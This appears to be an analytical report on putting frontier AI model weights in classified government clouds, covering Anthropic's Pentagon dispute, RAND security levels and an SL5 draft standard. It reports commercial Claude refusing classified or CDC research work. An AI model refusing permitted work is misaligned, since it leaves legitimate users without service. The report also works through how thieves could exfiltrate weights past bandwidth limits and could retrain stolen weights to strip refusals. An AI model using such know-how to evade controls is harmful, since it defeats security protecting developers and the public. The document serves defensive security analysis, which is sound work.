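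Suppose each provider has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in any year, and the breaches are independent. If one provider holds all the files, the chance of losing everything is 2 percent a year. If five providers hold a fifth each, the chance that at least one suffers a breach rises to 9.6 percent, but a single breach exposes only a fifth of the files. The average loss is the same, but the agencies would have more frequent breaches and far fewer catastrophic ones, which is a reasonable trade-off for an intelligence service. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the five clouds share some open-source software and hardware suppliers, and one flaw there could affect several clouds at once.

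The tradeoff is much worse for model weights. A developer that served its model from all five clouds would put a complete copy in each, and a thief would need only one. Under the same assumptions, the yearly chance of the model being stolen would rise from 2 percent to 9.6 percent.

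## Commercial AI models on classified clouds

AI developers now supply complete copies of their models' weights for classified clouds, where models from OpenAI and Anthropic have run since 2024. These deployments are the part of the precedent closest to frontier AI, but running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

### Serving, adapting and training

An agency can serve a finished commercial model without changing its weights, as Microsoft does with its static system. It can also train the model further on its own files, which changes the weights. Training a frontier model from scratch inside the region would be a much larger project.

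Only the serving of commercial models on classified clouds is well documented. Public evidence of adapting models to classified data is limited to talks and plans, and there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch in a classified region.

Agencies have good reason to be wary of adapting models, because a user who asks the right question may get a model to repeat something from its training data. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, says that an analyst who works on Iraq should not have access to secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology. If the agency trained a model on all its files, that analyst could ask it for the agents' real names.

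Agencies can avoid this problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the documents stay in a searchable library outside the model. Suppose the Iraq analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library that holds only documents she may read and passes the relevant reports to the model with her question. The model writes an answer from them, and the system can delete the exchange when she finishes. The model cannot reveal the agents in China because those files were neither in its training data nor given to it with her question.

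German also mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training language models on secret data, which immediately drew criticism. A model trained that way would probably need as much protection as the most sensitive file in its training data, so a developer that wanted to sell the same weights commercially would have to avoid training them on secret data.

Anthropic adapts its Claude Gov models for national security work before delivering them. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), these models handle classified material better than the commercial versions, which may refuse to work with it. The improvement does not show that Anthropic trained Claude Gov on real classified material, because a developer could teach a model to handle such material using invented documents that look classified.

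### What is running and what is only planned

According to Manson, Microsoft's GPT-4 system was still awaiting accreditation when it went live in May 2024, but Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, says the CIA was using it. In the same article, Larry Taxson, who ran the CIA office that helps agencies buy services under the C2E contract, said he was working with all five providers to bring commercial language models to classified systems. He hoped to do so by the end of that year or early in the next. The article is undated, but if he spoke in 2024, Claude's arrival in the AWS Top Secret cloud in January 2025 fits his timetable. No public record shows whether agencies bought it through C2E.

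Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with AWS, which supplied the cloud, and Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government and supplied the software platform. The department used Claude as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks. Microsoft's system had gone live a month earlier, so the claim may depend on treating Microsoft as a host rather than an AI company, or on excluding its system because it still awaited accreditation.

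The department has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin listed this as an undisputed fact in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits between Anthropic and the department. By then the department's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects. A frontier developer can therefore hold a Top Secret facility clearance and still sell to the public, but the clearance does not bring the weights of its commercial models inside the government's security boundary.

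The May 2026 agreements are broader but less definite. The War Department announced that eight companies "will provide resources to deploy" their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. The announcements listed no start dates or payments.

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, all build their own models, but Amazon and Oracle are at least as important as hosts, so the eight agreements do not mean eight new models. Oracle says it runs ten cloud regions for the government and its customers, at levels up to Top Secret (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The department also reports in its release that GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, has 1.3 million users. That figure does not show how many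 people use AI on classified networks, because in April 2026 the platform handled only unclassified work, German reported.

Of these projects, only the CoreWeave and Leidos plan expressly includes training in a classified facility. Leidos (2026) lists secure environments for training, fine-tuning and running models among the features "envisioned". According to the press release, the companies have not yet signed definitive agreements and may never do so. How much computing they install will depend on what the agencies need and what Congress funds. The release does not mention a developer training its next commercial model in such a facility.

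| Date | Model and developer | Host | Level | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4-based model, OpenAI | Microsoft | Air-gapped cloud for intelligence agencies | Live, but not accredited at launch | Manson |
| 2024 | Claude, Anthropic | AWS and Palantir | Classified defense networks | Operating before the 2026 dispute | German; Breaking Defense |
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic | AWS | Top Secret | Available to agencies | AWS News Feed |
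| March 2025 | Claude Gov, Anthropic | Anthropic's partners | National security users; exact level not given | Operating; Pentagon ordered its removal in March 2026 | Lin |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos, Anthropic | Not public | Not public | Press reports of use by the NSA | Lin; Breaking Defense |
| May 2026 | AI from eight companies | Several | IL6 and IL7 | Announced; no start dates | War Department |
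| July 2026 | No model named | CoreWeave, with Leidos | SCIF-accredited data centers | Planned; final agreements unsigned | Leidos |

### Weights go in, prompts stay in

The lawsuits produced the best public description of how a model gets into a classified system. Anthropic trains the model and gives a copy to the Defense Department or one of the department's main contractors. The cloud provider and the department then test the copy's security and behavior. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.

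Once the department approves the copy, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block an answer. Anthropic also cannot repair the model with a small update, the way AWS might repair a storage program. It has to train a replacement, which the department also tests. Lin found these facts undisputed.

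The model's weights move into the classified cloud, and the agency's prompts and the model's answers stay there. This protects the government's secrets from the developer and from anyone who breaks into the developer's network.

A classified cloud does much less to protect the developer's own secret, the model weights, because thieves can still attack the commercial copies of Claude outside it. Anthropic presumably also keeps a copy of Claude Gov, since it trained the model. The copy on the classified cloud adds another target.

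A foreign intelligence service that had the weights of the commercial Claude would have little reason to attempt the harder theft of Claude Gov's weights. It might prefer Claude Gov because that model refuses classified work less often, but it could retrain the commercial weights to remove refusals.

The developer's weights would be safer only if the exposed copies outside were removed or better protected, which none of these deployments requires.

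### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, by contrast, is a government laboratory with its own supercomputers. It runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of them, Venado, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an article from the think tank CSIS. If the models run on Venado itself, a copy of their weights must be there, but the transfer is an inference because the article does not describe one. The article also does not state the network's classification, who may handle the weights or whether OpenAI can remove them.

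Hosting a model at a weapons laboratory might deter some thieves. CSIS argues that the United States could mistake an attempt to steal a company's AI for nuclear espionage and respond much more harshly than it would to ordinary commercial theft. But that mistake could also start a confrontation between nuclear powers.

The laboratories' classified weapons systems are air-gapped, but AI training, data preparation and shared cloud tools often run on less restricted networks. CSIS expects attackers to turn to a laboratory's partners as the laboratory becomes harder to penetrate. OpenAI, one of those partners, has reported breaches by intruders looking for details of its model designs.

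### The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out

If Anthropic cannot see or change its model inside the boundary, only the model's training and the contract limit its use. Anthropic's usage policy bound the partners that supplied Claude to the Defense Department. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

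In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

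Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defense work or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department canceled an agreement worth up to $200 million. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his technology chief, Emil Michael, was still sending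 Amodei contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

On March 2, Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memo, which Lin quotes. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, leaving the department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought the danger had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and criticized the department in the press. He also accused the company of demanding a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

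Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department's position, stresses the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave this too little weight. Thayer's argument is the better one, because even a restriction that no software enforces could make a contractor hesitate during an operation.

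Anthropic replied that it had no access to Claude in the department's classified systems, could not see how the department used it and had no way to interfere. The department had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year. The company argued that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the contract instead of defending its position in public. Anthropic agreed that the department could choose another supplier but objected to being called a security threat.

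Amodei had explained the two restrictions in emails to Michael. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to obey the law would therefore not have satisfied him on that point.

Anthropic had the better evidence about technical control after delivery, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate a deployed model. The government has a stronger argument about Anthropic's influence before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude, so it influences what the model will refuse to do, and tests cannot cover every order that an officer might give. But the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to the companies that signed the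 May 2026 agreements.

### Two courts disagree

On August 27 Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she saw no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would do that. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company, though the department could buy AI from any vendor it chose.

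On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, did not require malice. It was enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory send updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

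Steptoe reports that the majority relied on two incidents, one in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency and another in which Anthropic supposedly objected that a military operation would break its terms. Both look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals appear to be the ones at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's role in the operation. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. These incidents are poor evidence that Claude Gov would fail during a battle, although the court was deciding only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable.

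On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favored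 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, defense contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but may use it elsewhere, and Anthropic can still work with other agencies. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), from the political website Freedom Bunker, reports that Michael told CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The ban may have had exceptions, since the press reported in the spring that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model for its hacking abilities.

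### Who is in charge inside the boundary?

Once the weights are on a classified cloud, the agency mostly decides how to use them. It writes the prompts, controls who has access and can keep running its copy after the developer objects. The developer could sue over a breach of contract, but it might never learn of one because it cannot see how the agency uses the model.

The cloud provider runs the machines and may pass on the developer's terms, but it depends on the agency for business. When the department ordered its contractors to remove Claude from defense work within 180 days, they had to choose between Anthropic's model and their contracts. A cloud provider facing that choice is unlikely to defend a developer's usage policy for long.

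The developer has most of its influence before delivery. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, negotiate the contract, or decline to supply a newer model. Declining is a real threat while models are improving quickly, because the agency's static copy falls behind. But the department reduced its dependence on Anthropic within two months by signing agreements with eight other companies. Michael told CNBC that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", Breaking Defense reported.

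The government also has power over the developer's commercial business. Amazon and Google are both defense contractors, and each owns at least a tenth of Anthropic, according to the disclosure in Anthropic's brief. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on all business with the company would have applied to them too. In June 2026, according to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models and lifted them on June 30, less than three weeks later. A developer that moved the only copies of its models into a government-controlled facility would give officials still more leverage, because they could stop its commercial service by cutting off access to the facility.

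Before its weights were moved, such a developer would need an agreement on who could run them, for what purposes, and how it could remove them. Anthropic had written terms, which the department had accepted for more than a year before demanding that the company drop them.

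## Protecting government data and protecting a developer's model weights

An AI developer could use the intelligence agencies' cloud contracts to argue for a similar arrangement of its own:

1. Classified clouds keep American secrets from other states.
2. Model weights are the same kind of asset as those secrets.
3. A developer could keep its weights behind the same separation and still sell its models to the public.

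If all three premises are true, moving into something like a Top Secret region would solve most of the developer's theft problem without ending its commercial business.

It is plausible that classified clouds keep secrets from other states, but no public test shows that an accredited region could withstand another state's best effort. Nextgov reported that when the CIA signed the C2S contract, many intelligence officials thought it risky to put Top Secret data on Amazon's hardware. Amazon has held such data for more than a decade without any publicly known theft by a foreign state, though a successful theft might well have stayed secret. An air gap also does little to stop insiders like the one behind the Vault 7 leak.

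### How weights differ from files

A foreign intelligence service would want both government data and a developer's model weights, and neither can be recovered once copied, but the two differ in most other ways.

| | Agency files | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The government | A private company with investors |
| Users | Cleared people who need the files for their jobs | Researchers before release, then anyone with an account |
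| Staff | Cleared US citizens | Mostly people without clearances, some of them foreign citizens |
| Need for outside data | Data comes in and the results mostly stay inside | Data and code come in for training; after release, prompts come in and answers go out all day |
| Useful life | Often decades | Perhaps a year or two as a leading product, longer as a weapon |

Model weights lose their commercial value quickly, which helps the developer. An agency may have to hide an informant's name for the informant's lifetime, but delaying a thief by a year removes much of the commercial value of stealing a model. The delay does less to reduce the danger, because a model that can help design a weapon can still do so after better models exist.

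Weights are also easier to guard than files in one respect. An analyst has to read a secret report to use it and can then repeat it from memory, but most people who use a model never need to see its weights, and nobody can memorize a trillion numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore recommends putting the weights behind software that lets people use the model but makes it hard to copy.

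The differences in owner and users are harder to overcome. The government can decide never to let a secret leave the building, and everyone entitled to use it can come inside. But a developer's customers are outside, and the developer earns money from its weights only by using them to answer those customers' requests.

### What can stay inside

The central objection to the precedent is that protecting government data is different from protecting a developer's model weights. The Next Web (2026) describes a commercial AI cloud as "built for the opposite of secrecy", with large shared regions that customers reach over the open internet.

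A customer sends a prompt to a server that holds the model's weights in memory, and the server sends back only an answer. But the server has to accept messages from strangers, and a flaw in its software could let one of them take control of it and copy the weights. A popular service also needs many servers, often in several data centers, and each data center needs a complete copy of the weights.

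RAND ran into the same problem. The highest security level in its report keeps weights on a network with no outside connection "except for production use", which means serving customers. The report also concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Developers also have secret models that no customer needs to access. These include models still in training, finished models that the developer is testing, and research copies that its scientists study to see how they work. CSIS lists unreleased weights among the high-value targets for states that lag behind in AI.

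How much this protection is worth depends on how long a model stays unreleased. If a developer sells each model two months after finishing it, isolation protects the finished weights for only two months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for AI developers, argues that as AI takes over AI research, developers will get more of a model's value from using it themselves and less from customers. The model most worth stealing might then be one that the developer never sells. This forecast relies partly on statements by OpenAI and Anthropic about their own progress, but it is the best reason to think that isolation and a commercial business could coexist.

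Training methods can also stay inside a secure data center, but they are harder to keep there, and the facility does little to protect a method that a researcher can explain in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, so that few people know a complete method. Protecting methods from the most capable states could also mean restricting employees' travel, remote work and communication.

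The reply therefore supports a weaker version of the third premise. A developer could keep some weights inside and sell others, but it could not protect the ones it sells the way agency files are protected.

### RAND's five security levels

Most proposals for protecting weights use the five security levels that RAND defined after interviewing more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

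| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a second login step after the password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software around the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate storage for weights, a hardware limit on outgoing data, four independent layers |
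| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that the security team expects to hold even if all the others fail. Defending against a state takes this many layers because the state may know of dozens of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and can exploit them one after another.

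The table weakens the argument from precedent. Protection equal to Top Secret is only one of many requirements at SL5, so a developer that copied every rule of a Top Secret region could still fall short of that level. At SL4, RAND suspected that a standard cloud service would not be enough but that a "more boutique service" might be, and a classified region is arguably such a service.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide to how much security a set of measures provides,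 not as a certification standard.

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Frontier developers are still well short of it. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. In a talk published as *Security*, the director of the group behind the SL5 standard said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops, which would fail even SL2. The talk may be out of date, and neither source is an audit. The newsletter also cites reports that an unauthorized group got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day the company announced the model's limited release. The group could use the model, but not necessarily copy its weights.

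### What the highest level asks of governments

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. It includes AI company managers, security officials, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need to. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

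The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts training and internal use on an air-gapped network. The weights sit in smaller isolated areas of that network called weight enclaves, each in a single facility. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave. Programmers must do interactive experiments elsewhere on the network, where a mistake cannot directly expose the weights. The network has no publicly accessible parts, so the draft does not cover serving ordinary customers.

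Much of this comes from the rules for classified computing. The buildings follow a selection of the SCIF rules, and the finished standard will build on IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from IL6 and adds controls for AI. It appears to come closer than any other published work to using the classified clouds as a model for AI security. It borrows the rules that a Secret cloud must meet, but neither it nor, apparently, any other published proposal cites C2S or C2E as evidence that a commercial developer could operate under them.

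A private company cannot copy the government's security clearances, so the draft replaces them with five levels of private vetting. It leaves open whether this would be good enough against a foreign intelligence service, and suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. One federal program that certifies trustworthy chip suppliers is closed to companies without government contracts.

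Accreditation is another gap. Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, certifies the building. That person's employer may be losing money every week the building stays closed. The draft lists the value of such self-certification as an open question.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the government to do much more. In an essay published no later than August 2025, it argues that companies will underinvest in security because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft and fear losing ground to rivals that spend less. It proposes that the Defense or Energy Department first build small pilot sites that can serve models but not train them from scratch. The government would later own full-scale secure data centers and run them jointly with companies. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber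 Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an employee's login, to find weaknesses before an enemy did.

IFP's models for this are the Energy Department's national laboratories, which contractors run for the government, and the screening of nuclear workers. These are better precedents than C2S for some purposes, because the government has long supervised private organizations that handle something dangerous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more cautious, saying only that companies may eventually need advice and support from intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5.

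Under these proposals, the government would provide AI developers with much of what the CIA already had before it hired Amazon, so the contracts are a weak guide to how a developer could get those things.

### Moving a terabyte through a narrow exit

One protection that suits weights much better than ordinary files is a limit on how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte model, with a trillion weights of one byte each, is a file of eight trillion bits. A thief with full use of the outgoing connection would need the following time to copy it:

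| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second | 93 days |
| 5 percent of the file per year | 20 years |

At a gigabit per second, the thief could finish overnight. At a megabit per second, the theft would take three months using the whole line, or six if legitimate work used half of it, so the security team would have a good chance of noticing. The limit has to be built into the hardware, such as a cable or device that cannot transmit faster, because an intruder could change a limit set in software.

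The last row is RAND's example for SL4, though RAND says more research is needed to choose the right figure. The example allows 50 gigabytes a year for a one-terabyte model, or about 1,600 bytes per second. This is plenty for a research group that mostly needs test scores and short reports from the secure side.

RAND's allowance of 1,600 bytes per second is unworkable for a public service. At six bytes per English word, it permits about 265 words per second, enough for six or seven customers at a time if each receives 40 words per second. A popular service that gives 100 million answers a day, averaging 300 words each, would send 180 gigabytes a day, more than three times RAND's allowance for a whole year. A connection that can carry those answers could also carry the entire model out in less than six days.

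Dividing the customers among many sites doesn't solve this. If each of 20 sites could leak at most 5 percent of the weights a year, a thief who controlled them all could take a different 5 percent from each and have the whole model within a year. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. They suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside and sending out only its conclusions, which saves some capacity but not nearly enough for 100 million answers a day.

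Limiting outbound bandwidth also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so the developer still needs searches and guards. Nor can it protect small secrets, since a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would get through in less than a tenth of a second at one megabit per second, and in about six seconds even under RAND's limit. An intruder might also compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and halve the time needed to send them out. The limit does not stop customers from collecting a model's answers and training an imitation on them, because customers are meant to receive those answers.

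The limit also makes some legitimate work harder, such as training one model across several sites that must exchange large amounts of data as they go. Under the draft standard, weight enclaves cannot connect directly to one another, and anything too big for the exit must travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this could make such training infeasible. It mentions an idea it calls speculative, in which couriers would bring the sites' results together once a day. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" over such limits, with some calling them an extremely useful safeguard and others an ineffective one that would severely harm legitimate work. Both views are reasonable for different uses, since the limit suits an internal research model but would cripple a chatbot.

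### One model in four designs

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April, tests it in May and June, and begins selling it in July. It saves copies of the weights during training, and by April these are nearly as valuable as the finished model. In the table, weights are "exposed" when a copy is on a network with an ordinary internet connection.

| Design | Training and testing | Sale to the public | When the weights become exposed |
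|---|---|---|---|
| Whole developer inside the government's boundary | Inside | Through a new outside connection | July, or never if only cleared customers can use it |
| Training inside, serving outside | Inside | On commercial servers | July |
| Government copy only | On commercial servers | On commercial servers | January |
| Commercial sites built to government standards | On an isolated private site | Through a restricted connection | July |

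If the whole developer moves inside, its researchers, code and training cluster are all behind the boundary from January. Until July the weights are as well protected as agency files, at least from outsiders. The developer then has to choose between selling only to cleared customers on classified networks, which would end most of its business, and connecting the facility to the internet. Connecting it removes the air gap and lets strangers send messages to the facility that also holds the developer's training methods and next model. An intruder who broke into the serving system might reach all of them.

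RAND found no existing way to serve customers at SL5, so it recommends developing tamper-resistant hardware that would hold a model's weights and release only its answers. Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in similar devices, which can use a key without revealing it. No such device yet exists for large models, but if engineers could build one, a developer could sell access to its model from inside the boundary with much less risk.

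**Training inside, serving outside.** The model is equally safe until the end of June. Then two authorized employees approve the release, and a courier takes an encrypted copy to the commercial data centers. From July, a thief can steal the model from those data centers, but the next model, the research copies and most records of how the developer trained them remain inside. The developer could instead sell a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. The large model's weights would then stay inside, but the smaller model would carry some of its abilities outside.

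Most of the difficulty is in bringing in training data and outside code, because an attacker could plant material in them that gives the model a hidden flaw. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated checks, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They admit that the best available checks do not stop a sophisticated attacker. The developer would also have to bring in what it learns from its customers, such as which answers they complain about.

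If the boundary belonged to a classified region, someone would have to confirm that the model contained no secrets before its release in July, as with anything that moves from a classified network to an unclassified one. Reviewers can check a report by reading it, but nobody can tell from a trillion weights whether a model has memorized a classified file. The developer would have to prove that the model had never been given one, which would be easier if no agency used the same network for its own work.

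When agencies use commercial models today, only the government's copy goes into a classified region, and only after testing. The developer trains the model on its own commercial systems, so the weights are exposed from the first saved copy in January. Securing the government's copy does not protect the others.

IFP proposes a variation that would help more, in which its pilot sites could act as "emergency" facilities for a model that turns out, after training, to need much better protection. If tests in May showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could move it to such a site and delete the commercial copies. This would protect the weights from then on but would not help if someone had already copied them in April.

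**Commercial sites built to government standards.** The developer or its cloud provider builds a secure site to the government's rules for buildings and networks. The weights stay isolated through June. In July the developer opens a connection that carries only prompts and answers, through simple special-purpose hardware that cannot run an intruder's programs. RAND includes such hardware at SL4. A criminal group would find this connection much harder to attack than an ordinary server, but RAND does not claim that it would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The connection would also need far more bandwidth than RAND's example limit.

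In this design, the developer keeps control of its business. Officials cannot cut off its commercial service by closing the building, a risk that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made more credible. The developer can also employ people who could not get a clearance. In exchange, it gives up government accreditation and, unless it makes a separate arrangement, classified warnings about who is planning to attack it.

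Training models inside a secure facility and serving them from outside it best fits what a developer can realistically hide. The facility does not have to belong to the government. A developer could train on a private isolated site, as described in the draft SL5 standard, and serve from ordinary data centers. It would learn a good deal from the technical rules for classified clouds without needing to become a tenant of one.

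### Private tenants in a Secret region

The closest thing to such a tenancy is AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, Amazon's June 2026 service for defense contractors. The contractor first needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which already supervises its classified computers. According to Amazon, AWS then sets up a private line from the contractor's existing secure building to the Secret region. The contractor has its own tenancy, a separate space in the shared region. MeriTalk quotes Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector business, as saying the services and security are the same.

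Under this arrangement, the government supervises a private company's system inside the boundary without owning it. Levy told Washington Technology that contractors had wanted this "for a long time" and that it took years of work with the two defense agencies that approve clouds and supervise contractors. Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits over three years to help organizations move into the boundary. An AI developer could try to negotiate a similar arrangement.

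Anthropic probably could not use this service for its commercial models, because the service is for "contractor-owned classified workloads" and ordinary commercial weights are not classified. The presidential order on classification applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Weights that a company trains with its own money, for its own customers, would normally not qualify, however dangerous they might be. Membership of the National Industrial Security Program might not be an obstacle, since Anthropic already has a facility clearance for Top Secret projects.

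The developer could qualify to use the region by training a model under a classified government contract. The weights might then be classified themselves, in which case the developer could not release or sell them to the public.

Access would be a problem even if the government made an exception, because a developer could not simply let its uncleared researchers log in from the office.

The Top Secret regions have a similar restriction. They accept some private companies, but only as "mission partners" of the government, according to AWS's *Top Secret cloud*. Amazon plans to expand AI computing in its classified regions and give federal agencies tools there for training and customizing models. A Secret region might one day have the chips and software a developer needs to train its next product, but the rules might still exclude the product because it lacks the required classification.

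## Size, cost and cleared staff at frontier scale

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips, warehouses and other long-lived assets, or roughly $600 million a day. According to GAO, the intelligence agencies could order at most $600 million under C2S in its first four years. A frontier developer would need far more machines than that contract paid for. It would also need staff cleared to work on them and someone to bear the cost if they stood idle.

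### From $600 million to $50 billion

On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced a much bigger program for the government, an investment of up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for federal customers (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025). Amazon expects the new data centers to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. It planned to break ground in 2026, but there appears to be no public report that it has.

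Commercial spending is larger still. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

| Sum | Amount | Multiple of the C2S ceiling | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2S, first four years | $600 million | 1 | The most the agencies could order |
| Amazon's government AI program | Up to $50 billion | 83 | A company's plan, with no completion date |
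| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 367 | A forecast of capital spending |
| Four companies, January to September 2026 | Over $515 billion | Over 858 | Money spent |
| Four companies, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | 1,200–1,233 | A forecast of capital spending |

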